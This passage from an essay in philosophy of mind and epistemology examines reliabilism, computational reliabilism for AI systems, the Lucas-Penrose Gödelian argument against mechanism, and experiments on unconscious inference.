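### Kornblith on inference and reflection

If reliability is enough, a creature could reason well without thinking about its reasons. Hilary Kornblith defends this view of animals in *On Reflection* (2012), where he contrasts a frog with a piping plover, a small shore bird. The frog snaps at one rolled pellet after another and never learns. A nesting plover fakes a broken wing to lure predators away, but it stops doing this for a particular animal once it learns that the animal is harmless. In a passage Boghossian quotes, Kornblith says the plover is reasoning, because its representational states interact "on the basis of their content".

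Boghossian objects that mere association can depend on content too. In his example, a depressed man thinks of the world's suffering whenever he thinks that he is having fun, but he does not infer one thought from the other. The example is also awkward for reliabilists, because the world does contain a great deal of suffering. The man's habit therefore never leads him from a truth to a falsehood, so by their standard his belief would seem to be justified.

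Kornblith could answer that the plover combines new information with what it already knows, while nothing in the example suggests that the man's habit would change if he learned something new. A reliabilist could also describe the man's habit more broadly, as going from any cheerful thought to whatever gloomy one comes to mind, which would often lead to falsehoods. But the reliabilist then has to explain why the broader description is the right one.

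Kornblith also argues that philosophers overrate reflection, in which people stop to assess their beliefs and their reasons for them. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, sets out one of his arguments roughly as follows:

1. Reflection helps people to know things only so far as it reliably leads to the truth.
2. It is reliable only if people can reliably identify the reasons for which they hold their beliefs.
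3. Psychological research shows that they cannot.
4. So reflection does little or nothing to help people know things.

Kornblith's other argument is that reflection doesn't reliably change people's minds for the better.

Ambardekar accepts the psychological findings for the sake of argument but rejects the second premise, because people can reflect without introspection. A juror can ask whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict without knowing what first made her suspicious. Ambardekar replies that Kornblith's other argument applies only to people who reflect alone. People also reflect together, when someone disagrees and asks for reasons, and nobody has shown that this fails to improve their beliefs, though Ambardekar doesn't claim to have shown that it does improve them.

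Kornblith is right that reflection does not automatically add reliability. Suppose 90 of someone's 100 conclusions are true. If she reviews them and withdraws 5 false ones and 5 true ones, 85 of the remaining 90 are true, or about 94 per cent. If she instead withdraws 1 false one and 9 true ones, 81 of the remaining 90 are true, which is still 90 per cent. Review improves reliability only if it withdraws a larger share of the false conclusions than of the true ones. The same is true of a program that reviews its own output, whether or not it is aware of doing so.

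### Norman and Mr. Truetemp

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes BonJour's best-known objection to reliabilism. A man called Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance, but he has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day this power makes him believe that the President is in New York, though he has no image of the President there. BonJour thinks that Norman's belief is not justified, although the process that produced it is reliable.

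Keith Lehrer gives a similar example, Mr. Truetemp. A surgeon has secretly put a device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate beliefs about it. He is only slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, and he has never checked his beliefs against a thermometer. When he believes it is 104 degrees, he is right, but Lehrer denies that he knows it. Like the super-blindsighter, both men have accurate beliefs that simply occur to them.

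Goldman had already added a condition that may deal with Norman. Under this condition, a belief is unjustified if the person had another reliable way of thinking available that would have led him to give it up. In Goldman's example, Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, falsely tell him that his memories of being seven are not genuine. Jones ignores them and goes on believing his memories, which are accurate. Goldman thinks these beliefs are unjustified because Jones could have taken account of what his parents said, which would have led him to give up the beliefs. In a later book, Goldman suggested that Norman fails the same test. Norman could have reasoned that if he were clairvoyant, he would probably have noticed by now that his hunches kept coming true.

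This condition is harder for more capable systems to meet. The small machine that applies *modus ponens* has no other way of thinking, so it meets the condition automatically. A system that could check its answers but doesn't might fail to meet it.

Other reliabilists ask where the process came from. Jack Lyons holds that a belief that doesn't rest on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through both learning and innate constraints, as human vision did. Norman's power seems more like the result of a recent accident, and Truetemp's device is not the product of learning. Virtue reliabilists, such as Ernest Sosa and John Greco, hold that a person knows something when she gets it right through her own stable abilities. Truetemp's success is due to the surgeon's device, which has no connection with the rest of his thinking. But if he had lived with the device for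 twenty years and learned to rely on it, it would be harder to say that the ability was not his own. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn (2020) say in *Why No True Reliabilist Should Endorse Reliabilism* that virtue reliabilism reduces to the original theory, as they have argued elsewhere.

Goldman and Lyons each add a condition because they think reliability alone is not quite enough for justification. But neither condition requires experience or insight, and a machine could in principle meet both. A trained neural network, for example, acquires its abilities by learning within limits set by its design.

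### The new evil demon

Norman's belief seems unjustified even though a reliable process produced it. Several philosophers raised the reverse case, the *new evil demon problem*, in the mid-1980s. Suppose a demon gives people experiences exactly like ours, but nothing they seem to see is there. The process that forms their perceptual beliefs is unreliable, since nearly all of those beliefs are false. Yet the beliefs seem justified, because these people respond to their experiences as sensibly as we do.

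In one reply to the demon objection, Goldman later distinguished two kinds of justification. A belief is *strongly* justified if a reliable process produced it, and *weakly* justified if the process was unreliable but the believer had no way of telling. The demon's victims would have only weak justification. Juan Comesaña instead argues that the sentence "she is justified", said of a victim, has two readings. It is true if her way of forming beliefs is judged by its reliability in our world, and false if it is judged by its reliability in hers.

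Lyons points out that the victims' inferences are still conditionally reliable, which is the most useful reply for a theory of reasoning. A victim who infers "the streets are wet" from "it rained" and "if it rained, the streets are wet" has reasoned as well as the woman, and only the victim's inputs are bad. The same is true of a computer that applies a sound rule to false data.

Goldman also considered a benevolent demon who makes people's wishes come true, so that wishful thinking is reliable. Most people would still call the resulting beliefs unjustified. Goldman was unsure how to respond, and considered counting only a process's success in environments that nobody manipulates, or only its reliability in the actual world. Finally, he suggested that a theory needs to explain why people *call* beliefs justified, and that this depends on which processes they believe to be reliable. He later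 developed this idea into a two-stage account. People first form mental lists of processes they consider reliable or unreliable, and then judge a particular belief by whether its source resembles something on one of the lists. Clairvoyance resembles other powers that most people distrust, so they judge that Norman is unjustified even when they are told that his power works.

This may well be a good account of people's judgements, but it weakens the case for reliabilism as an account of justification. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn argue that the main reason to be a reliabilist is that true beliefs are worth having. We learn which processes lead to true beliefs partly through experiments, and the results are often surprising. Someone who keeps adjusting the theory to match people's intuitions about imaginary cases gives up this reason for holding it. A reliabilist who agrees could accept that Norman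 is justified and the intuition is mistaken.

### Which success rate counts

The most widely discussed difficulty for reliabilism is the *generality problem*, which Goldman foresaw in 1979. Every belief results from a particular series of events, but that series belongs to many kinds of process, and these may differ in how often they lead to the truth. Suppose someone asks a language model to solve an equation, and the question is worded much like the examples in its training data. The model's answer belongs to at least three kinds, with these imaginary success rates:

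| Kind of process | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| This model answering any question | 90% |
| This model answering questions about algebra | 97% |
| This model answering questions about algebra worded like its training data | 99% |

If a justified belief must come from a process that is right at least 95 per cent of the time, someone who believes the answer is unjustified by the first figure and justified by the other two. A model can also do worse on some questions in a broad category than its overall success rate suggests. If four fifths of the algebra questions have familiar wording and the model gets 99 per cent of those right, it must get about 89 per cent of the others right to score 97 per cent overall, since 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 89 = 97. The narrowest category, "this model answering this question on this occasion", has a success rate of either 0 or 100 per cent, which is useless as a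 measure of reliability.

Some descriptions are easy to exclude, such as one that mentions the user's green socks, because the socks have no effect on the answer. James Beebe proposed dividing the cases until no further relevant division would change the success rate. His method favours the third description over the second, because wording affects the success rate. But Dutant and Olsson argue that this method either gives no definite result or makes reliability the same as truth. If any division is allowed, one can always separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

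Goldman suggested that a relevant process must accept beliefs about any subject as inputs. Otherwise, believing whatever the Pope says would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible, and Goldman doubted that it would justify anything. This restriction would also explain why nobody is justified in inferring Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the Peano axioms. That step never leads from a truth to a falsehood, but it is not a general process, and someone who regularly went straight from axioms to interesting claims would usually be wrong. The restriction seems too strict, though, since a doctor's ability to infer a disease from certain symptoms is also limited to one subject.

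Lyons would identify a process by its psychological procedure and any conditions that affect it, such as the lighting in the case of vision. Applying this to a language model would mean finding out whether it handles familiar and unfamiliar wording the same way internally. Erik Olsson relies on ordinary usage instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions, the viewers tended to choose the same verbs to describe how the characters reached them. People have much less practice describing how a language model reaches an answer, so they may not agree as readily.

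Even a good description of the process doesn't settle which possible inputs to count when measuring its reliability. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* points out that an AI system is typically reliable over a substantial range of inputs but unreliable over all possible ones, and argues that describing the process in more detail does not solve this problem. The system's reliability may also change when the developer updates the model.

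Assessing whether the model's conclusions are reliably true doesn't require choosing a single rate, because all three figures are correct answers to different questions. A user who can tell only that her question is about algebra should rely on the 97 per cent, while an engineer who knows the training data can use the 99 per cent. The problem is more serious for justification. If the right rate depends on what the user or engineer knows, then justification depends partly on the believer's own information, which Goldman wanted to avoid. Comesaña replies that his opponents face a similar problem, because everyone needs to explain what it is to base a belief on a reason, and doing so also requires choosing between broad and narrow descriptions.

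### Computational reliabilism

Anyone who understands *modus ponens* can prove that the small machine preserves truth. But nobody can follow all the calculations behind a weather simulation or a language model's answer. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls such processes *epistemically opaque*. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argued that people can still be justified in believing the results of computer simulations if the simulations are reliable. They named four sources of reliability:

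- **Verification and validation:** checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world.
- **Robustness analysis:** checking whether the results survive changes in the model's assumptions.
- **History:** a record of which methods have worked and which have failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** the competence of the people who build and use the simulation.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends this view, called *computational reliabilism*, to machine learning and sorts the evidence of reliability into three types. These are technical performance, such as accuracy and error rates, how well the system incorporates scientific knowledge, and how the wider community tests and debates its results. For instance, when an AI system identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19, other researchers warned that the drug might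 harm patients with weak immune systems, and the developers accepted this limit.

Durán argues that accuracy is not enough, using the example of a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from about 1,850 identity photographs. They reported about 95 per cent accuracy. When they retrained the network with random labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original accuracy reflected some real difference between the two sets of pictures. Durán says that nobody would be justified in believing on this basis that someone is a criminal, because the network has no connection with what is known about crime, and what counts as a crime depends on society.

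His conclusion is right, but ordinary reliabilism can explain most of it. About 40 per cent of the photographs showed people wanted for or convicted of crimes. Suppose the network correctly classified 95 per cent of both groups in a population where only 1 per cent were criminals. Out of 10,000 people, it would correctly identify 95 criminals and wrongly identify 495 others, so about five in six of the people it called criminals would be innocent. Scientific knowledge and public debate help people find such problems, so they provide evidence about reliability rather than being additional parts of it.

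A track record also has to come from independent checks. In an example from Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne trusts her fuel gauge without question. Each time she looks, she concludes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and after many such readings she infers that the gauge is accurate. She has never compared it with anything else, so it would have passed this test even if it were broken. Similarly, a language model that graded its answers by answering the same questions again could get a perfect record even if those answers were wrong.

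Humphreys objects that a single terrible mistake can be a reason to stop regarding a system as reliable, even if it hardly changes the success rate. One example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which used software that had worked well on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket began to break up and destroyed itself because its horizontal speed was too large a number for the software to store. Durán (2025) replies in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that such errors occur when an indicator of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and that people should then suspend or revise their assessment of the system. In this case, formal checks of the software would have found the fault. The range of inputs also matters here, because the software's good record came from a rocket that flew differently.

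Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, make two other criticisms. First, a computer's results lead to beliefs only through a user. If a rescue robot's screen displays "door, 100%", a novice may become certain that there is a door, while an engineer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same display can be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. Second, computational reliabilism does not specify how much reliability is enough, which they argue depends on what is at stake. They add that a responsible user needs reasons to think the system is reliable, and that most people can get these only from certificates and other people's expertise.

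Users also need to know what to do when they disagree with a system. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers whether doctors should defer to whichever is more reliable, the doctor or the system, and concludes that computational reliabilism does not yet settle the matter. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) propose assessing the person and the system together as a single process. They cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which human-AI teams often did better than people alone, but on average did not beat the better of the two working alone. Adding a human who can think about the reasons therefore does not guarantee better conclusions.

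### Belief, responsibility and understanding

Goldman's rules apply to beliefs, but he does not explain what it takes to have one. If a machine has beliefs and they come from reliable processes, on his theory they may be justified and even amount to knowledge, whether or not the machine feels anything. If Smithies is right that only conscious beings have beliefs, the theory applies only to the people who use the machine, whose beliefs can still be justified.

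Reliability doesn't settle whether a reasoner is responsible for its conclusions either. The philosopher Mark Richard thinks people can be responsible for conclusions they did not consciously draw. Someone whose new light bulb doesn't work may suddenly think that he probably pulled a wire loose. He was not aware of any reasoning, but he can be responsible for the belief because he can keep or reject it, much as a quality control manager can be responsible for products she didn't make. Boghossian replies that deciding whether to keep the belief takes explicit reasoning, so responsibility still depends on explicit reasoning. A program could also review its conclusions and reject some, which might make it more reliable, but that wouldn't settle whether anyone should blame it for its mistakes.

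Suppose a student learns from a very reliable program that a theorem is true. A reliabilist can say that she knows it, even though she doesn't understand why it is true. She could come to understand why by working through a proof. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn think reliabilists ought to hold that true belief is all that matters. On that view, the main benefit of working through the proof would be the further truths it helped her reach. BonJour would say that she had also gained a reason of her own for believing the theorem.

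## Whether human insight reaches truths that no machine can prove

Searle and Smithies allow that a machine without understanding or experience could give all the answers a person gives. The philosopher J. R. Lucas denied this in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). He argued that for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a truth about numbers that people can see but the machine can never prove. His argument relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

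### Gödel's theorem

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules exact enough for a computer to check whether any sequence of formulas is a proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system that includes a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that its language contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Some weaker systems, such as one with addition but no multiplication, can prove or disprove every statement in their language.

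Gödel's proof constructs a statement that the system cannot settle. He began by giving every formula a number. Suppose the symbol "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 2. Using these codes as exponents of successive primes gives the formula 0 = 0 the number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Since 90 breaks down into primes in only one way, anyone can work back from it to the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it can have a number too.

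Checking a proof then becomes a calculation. The statement that one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another is a statement of arithmetic, and the system can prove or disprove it for any two particular numbers.

The next step is to find a sentence about its own number. One formula, with a blank where *y* stands, reads "No number codes a proof of the sentence that results from putting *y* into the blank in formula number *y*." This formula has a number of its own, say *n*. Putting *n* into its blank gives a sentence, G, about the result of putting *n* into the blank in formula number *n*. That result is G itself, so G is true if and only if the system cannot prove G.

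Suppose the system could prove G. Some number would code the proof, and the system could confirm this by calculation. It would then prove that G is provable, which amounts to proving that G is false. So if the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true. If we assume slightly more than consistency, the system cannot disprove G either. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a similar sentence for which consistency alone is enough.

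The system can carry out part of this reasoning itself by proving the conditional "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove that it was consistent, it could derive G by *modus ponens*. A consistent system of this kind cannot derive G, so it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

G can still be proved in other systems. Adding G to the axioms, for example, gives a new system that proves G in one line but has a different Gödel sentence.

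### Lucas's argument

Lucas pointed out that any machine has a definite number of basic operations and initial assumptions. Someone could write these down as rules and axioms, so whatever the machine can prove is a theorem of some formal system. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it cannot prove that system's Gödel sentence. But Lucas thought any rational being could follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true. He concluded that no machine could be a complete model of the mind.

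A mechanist might build a second machine with the first machine's Gödel sentence as an extra axiom, or one that keeps adding new Gödel sentences by rule. Lucas replied that even an endless series of additions must come from a finite rule, so the improved machine has a Gödel sentence too. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist must describe a particular machine and Lucas then finds a truth it cannot prove. Alan Turing had already called such a victory petty, since some other machine could always prove the sentence. Lucas accepted that the sentence was trivial and that machines might do better than people in nearly every other respect, but he thought a single difference was enough to show that minds are not machines.

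He also connected the difference with self-consciousness. He argued that a conscious being can consider its own performance without an extra part, while a machine that takes its own performance into account becomes a different machine. Gödel's coding counts against this, because it lets a system express claims about its own proofs without any addition. The system still cannot prove one particular claim, but it is not obvious that people do any better.

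### Whether people can see that a system is consistent

Hilary Putnam raised the standard objection in 1960. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove this conditional too. To know that G itself is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is highly implausible that people can always see whether a system is consistent, and there is wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's fail.

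Logicians have been wrong about whether a system is consistent. In 1932 Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that his incompleteness theorem would not apply to a system Church had devised, and Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved that system inconsistent. In other cases, insight seems to be no help. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is added to ordinary arithmetic as an axiom. If the conjecture is false, ordinary arithmetic can disprove it by checking a counterexample, so the enlarged system is inconsistent. If it is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. Seeing whether the system is consistent is therefore as hard as settling the conjecture, which mathematicians had worked on for two centuries when Lucas wrote.

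Lucas replied that people can argue informally for a system's consistency from outside it. Gerhard Gentzen rigorously proved the consistency of standard arithmetic in 1936, using a principle that standard arithmetic cannot prove. But a machine with Gentzen's principle among its axioms could produce the same proof. Lucas also argued that people must assume their own consistency to think at all. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the reply that people might have to assume this and still be inconsistent.

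Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that machines can establish more about their own consistency than Lucas supposed. He describes a procedure that takes any derivation in standard arithmetic and constructs a proof, within the same system, that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. Standard arithmetic can prove that this procedure always works, but it still cannot prove the subject of Gödel's second theorem, a single formula covering all derivations at once. Artemov admits that a trick procedure could meet the same formal conditions without giving anyone a reason to believe in consistency, so he also requires the procedure to come from a genuine informal proof. His result makes it harder to claim that a machine can establish nothing about its own consistency. But the machine still cannot prove Lucas's sentence, so Putnam's objection weakens Lucas's argument more.

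### Contradictions in people and machines

In standard logic, an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own Gödel sentence. Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, like the occasional malfunctions of a machine. People withdraw a contradiction when they notice it, but an inconsistent machine could assert anything.

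Someone could design a machine to withdraw its contradictions too. The logician Hartley Rogers imagined one that provisionally accepts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and drops any that turn out to cause a contradiction. Lucas said that Gödel's method would still apply to this machine because it follows rules. But the theorem requires a mechanical way to list a system's theorems, and there may be no way to list just the statements that this machine will never drop. Lucas's better reply was that the machine might permanently accept the denial of a Gödel sentence, because the denial is false but consistent with the machine's other axioms. People who try out new axioms run a similar risk.

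Language models also contradict themselves, and the same calculation produces both their contradictions and their correct answers. If everything a model writes counts as a theorem, the model is inconsistent and Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. If its contradictions count as malfunctions, we face the problem Kripke raised of specifying what the model was supposed to do.

### Benacerraf's unidentified program

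In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, Benacerraf (1967) doubted that Lucas had found anything that only people can do. A machine cannot derive its Gödel sentence from its own axioms by its own rules, but neither can Lucas. He can offer an informal argument for the sentence, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a machine from doing the same.

Benacerraf then worked out what the theorems do imply. Suppose a woman can prove only truths, and can prove this about herself. There is then no program of which all these claims are true:

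1. She can prove that the program includes basic arithmetic.
2. She can prove that whatever the program proves follows from things she can prove.
3. The program proves everything that follows from things she can prove.

Truths never imply a contradiction, so she can use the second claim to show that the program is consistent. By the third claim, the program can then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it must be inconsistent. But everything the program proves follows from things she can prove, so those things would imply a contradiction, which truths cannot do.

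Lucas would conclude that no program can prove everything a human mathematician can. Benacerraf pointed out that the mathematician might be a machine whose program is too complicated for her to identify. Even if someone showed her the program, she might be unable to prove that it proves only what she can prove. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas later replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him find the Gödel sentence for any program. With their help he might be able to write the sentence down, but he would still need to know that the program was consistent.

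In an appendix, Benacerraf raised a difficulty for his own argument, using the sentence "I cannot prove this sentence." If the woman could prove it, it would be true, and so she could not prove it. She therefore cannot prove it, but this reasoning looks like a proof of that sentence. The contradiction comes from assuming that she can prove that everything she can prove is true, and it arises whether or not she is a machine.

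C. H. Whiteley made a related point in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Other people can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself. This hardly shows that other people have a different kind of mind from his.

### Penrose and non-computable physics

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The second book contains a new version, which Penrose (1996) restated in a reply to his critics. A mathematician supposes that a system F captures every method of proof that people could in principle use. If so, F proves only truths, and so does F′, which is F with this supposition as an extra axiom. The Gödel sentence of F′ is then true, and F′ cannot prove it. But she has just derived that sentence from the supposition by human reasoning, which F′ should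 be able to reproduce. She concludes that the supposition is false for F and for any other system. The argument does not require her to know that F is her own system.

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) found this version more interesting than the earlier one, but objected that it is contradictory for anyone to know that their own reasoning is sound. Penrose answered that the contradiction arises only if a reasoner can make claims of every kind, and he restricted his argument to claims that a particular computation will never finish. A reasoner that makes only such claims, and is always right, could trust itself without contradiction.

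This restriction may avoid the paradox, but the argument still assumes that human methods of proof never lead to a falsehood. Penrose says he is describing an idealised mathematician. Real mathematicians have adopted inconsistent axioms, so a conclusion about the ideal one does not rule out a computer that can do what a real brain does.

Penrose infers that conscious understanding involves something no computation can reproduce. He thinks consciousness arises from quantum processes in the brain, and that explaining it may take a revolution in physics. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to digital consciousness, includes the Gödelian argument as a reason to think that consciousness goes beyond what computers can do. But the argument concerns what people can prove, so even if it succeeded, we would still need separate evidence that experience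 gives people this ability, or that quantum physics explains it. Penrose looks for the source of insight in physics, so he also disagrees with Lewis about what follows. If Penrose is right, a purely physical brain can have insight, although a computer cannot.

### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel made a more cautious claim in a 1951 lecture, which Koellner (2018) examines in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. Gödel argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are problems about whole numbers that people could never solve, and he allowed that both might be true.

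Suppose that people can prove only truths, and that some machine can prove exactly what they can. The machine's Gödel sentence is true, but the machine cannot prove it, so people cannot prove it. They cannot disprove it either, because it is true. It is therefore a problem that no human could solve.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, partly because he thought reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. But he recognised that his theorems do not prove this. He said the mind might be a machine that cannot fully understand its own workings, and Benacerraf reached a similar conclusion sixteen years later.

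Koellner formalizes the argument under assumptions that are very generous to Lucas and Penrose. The ideal mind in it knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that even these assumptions do not imply that the mind surpasses every machine. For real people, the claim is false in one sense, because each person proves only finitely many theorems in a lifetime and a computer can print any finite list.

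### Missing proofs and false conclusions

If Lucas's argument worked, every consistent machine that can do arithmetic would miss at least one truth that people can see. Missing it would not make any of the machine's conclusions false. A machine with true axioms and truth-preserving rules never proves a falsehood, but it cannot prove its Gödel sentence. An inconsistent machine could prove that sentence, along with every false statement. Gödel's and Turing's results may still matter for how far people can trust AI systems. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) examines this question, though its stated aim, unlike that of Lucas and Penrose, is not to separate AI from human reasoning.

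The gap has not stopped machines from working on the problems mathematicians care about most. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof has about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read, but a proof checker confirmed it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. This does not refute Lucas, who expected machines to outdo people in most ways, but it makes his one exception look less important, since nobody needed a special human insight to reach this truth.

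Some mathematicians were disappointed for a different reason: the proof did not give people the understanding these mathematicians value. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Terence Tao as saying that people had learned almost nothing mathematically from the proof. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Eugenia Cheng, who compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest in the name of mountaineering. Their complaint is closer to BonJour's concern with insight than to Lucas's claim about what machines can prove.

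## Evidence from human reasoning and felt insight

Lucas and Penrose assumed that people can see mathematical truths, and BonJour thought that every justified inference depends on seeing that the conclusion follows. Psychologists have tested how much people's reasoning depends on awareness and how often people are right when an answer suddenly seems obvious.

### Modus ponens with a hidden premise

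In *Deduction without awareness*, Reverberi, Pischedda and colleagues (2012) showed students a sentence such as "if there is a 3 then there is an 8" and asked them to remember it. A digit then appeared for a twentieth of a second between two strings of random characters, which made it very hard to see. The students then saw another digit and pressed a key to say whether it was odd or even. If the hidden digit was 3, *modus ponens* leads to 8. A student who had drawn that conclusion, even without noticing, should have judged 8 faster because it was already in mind.

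The researchers included the 41 of 54 students who remembered the sentences well enough, and none of the 41 reported noticing a hidden digit. On average, these students judged the 8 about 21 milliseconds faster after a hidden 3 than after an unrelated digit.

No other form of argument had a reliable effect. A hidden 8 did not prepare the students for 3, so they had not simply linked the two numbers in both directions. They also did not respond faster when the conclusion followed by disjunctive syllogism, which leads from "there is not a 3 or there is an 8" and "there is a 3" to "there is an 8". In a later experiment with another 27 students, the effect for "if ... then" appeared again, at about 17 milliseconds, but "every 3 is together with an 8" did not produce it. The disjunctive and "every" arguments are as valid as the "if ... then" argument, so the students were not responding to validity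 in general. The results fit Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's suggestion that *modus ponens* is built into the mind and operates on sentences of the right form.

It is less certain that the premise was unconscious. When the researchers told a new group to look for the hidden character, 13 people correctly identified it as a letter or a digit 56 per cent of the time, slightly better than chance. In another experiment, 43 people named the hidden digit correctly 21 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers then analysed only the 18 people who had done no better than chance, and found an advantage of 14 milliseconds for *modus ponens*.

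Shanks (2016) explains in *Regressive research* why selecting people this way is risky. A score on an awareness test depends partly on luck, so some people who score at chance can really see a little. The test in this experiment had 96 trials and a cut-off of 16 per cent. Someone who could truly identify 15 per cent of the digits would score below the cut-off about six times in ten and count as unaware.

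No independent team appears to have repeated the study. The same specific effect appeared in four groups of students at one university, which is fair evidence that people apply *modus ponens* without being asked to. But the students always saw the first premise clearly, and classifying an 8 more quickly is much less than believing that there is an 8.

### Hidden sums

Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, made the bolder claim that people can solve equations they are not aware of seeing. They showed an equation such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" to one of a participant's eyes and rapidly changing coloured shapes to the other. The shapes can keep the equation out of awareness for up to two seconds. The participant then read aloud a visible number, and did so faster if it was the answer to the hidden equation.

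This first result came from fewer than twenty people, after the researchers excluded anyone who seemed to have seen the equations. A second experiment gave a similar result for subtraction, but neither found any effect for addition, which is easier. The researchers did find a small effect when they switched to sums of two digits and asked people to judge whether a visible sum was correct. People made mistakes on 3.2 per cent of trials when the hidden sum had the same answer as the visible one, and on 4.4 per cent when it did not.

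Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously?* (2017) describes the first attempt to repeat the work. A team using the same materials reported the opposite pattern, an effect for addition but not for subtraction. Puzzled, Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann asked both teams for their data. According to Snopes (2017), they found a coding error in the replication. Neither effect remained after the correction, and the team retracted its paper.

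Moors and Hesselmann also reanalysed the original data. For subtraction alone, the statistical model that fitted best still included an effect, but the evidence for it was weak. When they analysed addition and subtraction together, the best model included no effect. They also did not find a pattern common in research on numbers, in which thinking of 2 makes people respond faster to 3 than to 8. When they used each response time to predict whether the visible number had matched the hidden answer, they were right only 51 to 53 per cent of the time. Ran Hassin, the senior researcher on the original study, told Snopes that the central reanalyses supported his team's conclusion. The analysis of subtraction alone does give it weak support.

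In a later report, *A direct replication*, Karpinski, Briggs and Yale (2019) found evidence of unconscious subtraction in 94 people but described the effect as weak.

In a related study, François Ric and Dominique Muller reported that people could follow a hidden instruction to add two hidden digits, and recognised the sum faster as a result. Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, repeated the test in two experiments, with 126 people in each and three times as many trials per person as the original, but found no effect in either. They had published their plan before collecting the data, so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Their combined sample gave them a 99.9 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for.

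The evidence that people can process language unconsciously has also been challenged. Sklar and colleagues had reported that people became aware of nonsensical phrases such as "I ironed coffee" through the coloured shapes about 19 milliseconds sooner than sensible ones. If so, people must have combined the meanings of the words before becoming aware of them. But Rabagliati and colleagues (2018), in *The importance of awareness for understanding language*, concluded that consciousness may well be necessary for tasks of this kind.

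### Simple and complex decisions

Researchers have hidden words and numbers in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* (Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues, 2026) therefore used one method throughout and varied only the decision participants had to make. The 40 participants read sentences one word at a time, and the last word appeared for about 32 milliseconds between strings of random letters.

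| Decision | What the participant knows | Hidden word | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | The question is whether to hire Edward | "stupid" or "clever" | 58% |
| **With context** | Mary wants to hire a physicist | "physicist" or "accountant" | 54% |
| **With inference** | Mary wants to hire someone with a science degree | "physicist" or "accountant" | 52% |

The first two results were reliably better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the third was not. But the difference between 54 and 52 per cent was too small to show that unconscious thought fails when inference is required, and Remiszewski and colleagues say that they did not find a sharp boundary.

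When the last word was clearly visible, people answered correctly 94 per cent of the time. Seeing the word made far more difference than the kind of decision did. This suggests another explanation for failures in such experiments. A word shown for a thirtieth of a second leaves only a faint trace in the brain, which may be too weak to combine with other information, whether or not combining it requires experience. Testing whether experience itself matters would require an unseen premise that left as strong a trace as a seen one, but these methods hide a word by weakening the brain's processing of it.

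### Why silence is weak evidence

All these experiments also need a way to establish that a person had no experience of the premise. The simplest is to ask, but people differ in how much they must see before they say they saw something. Someone who glimpsed a blur that might have been a 3 may answer "nothing".

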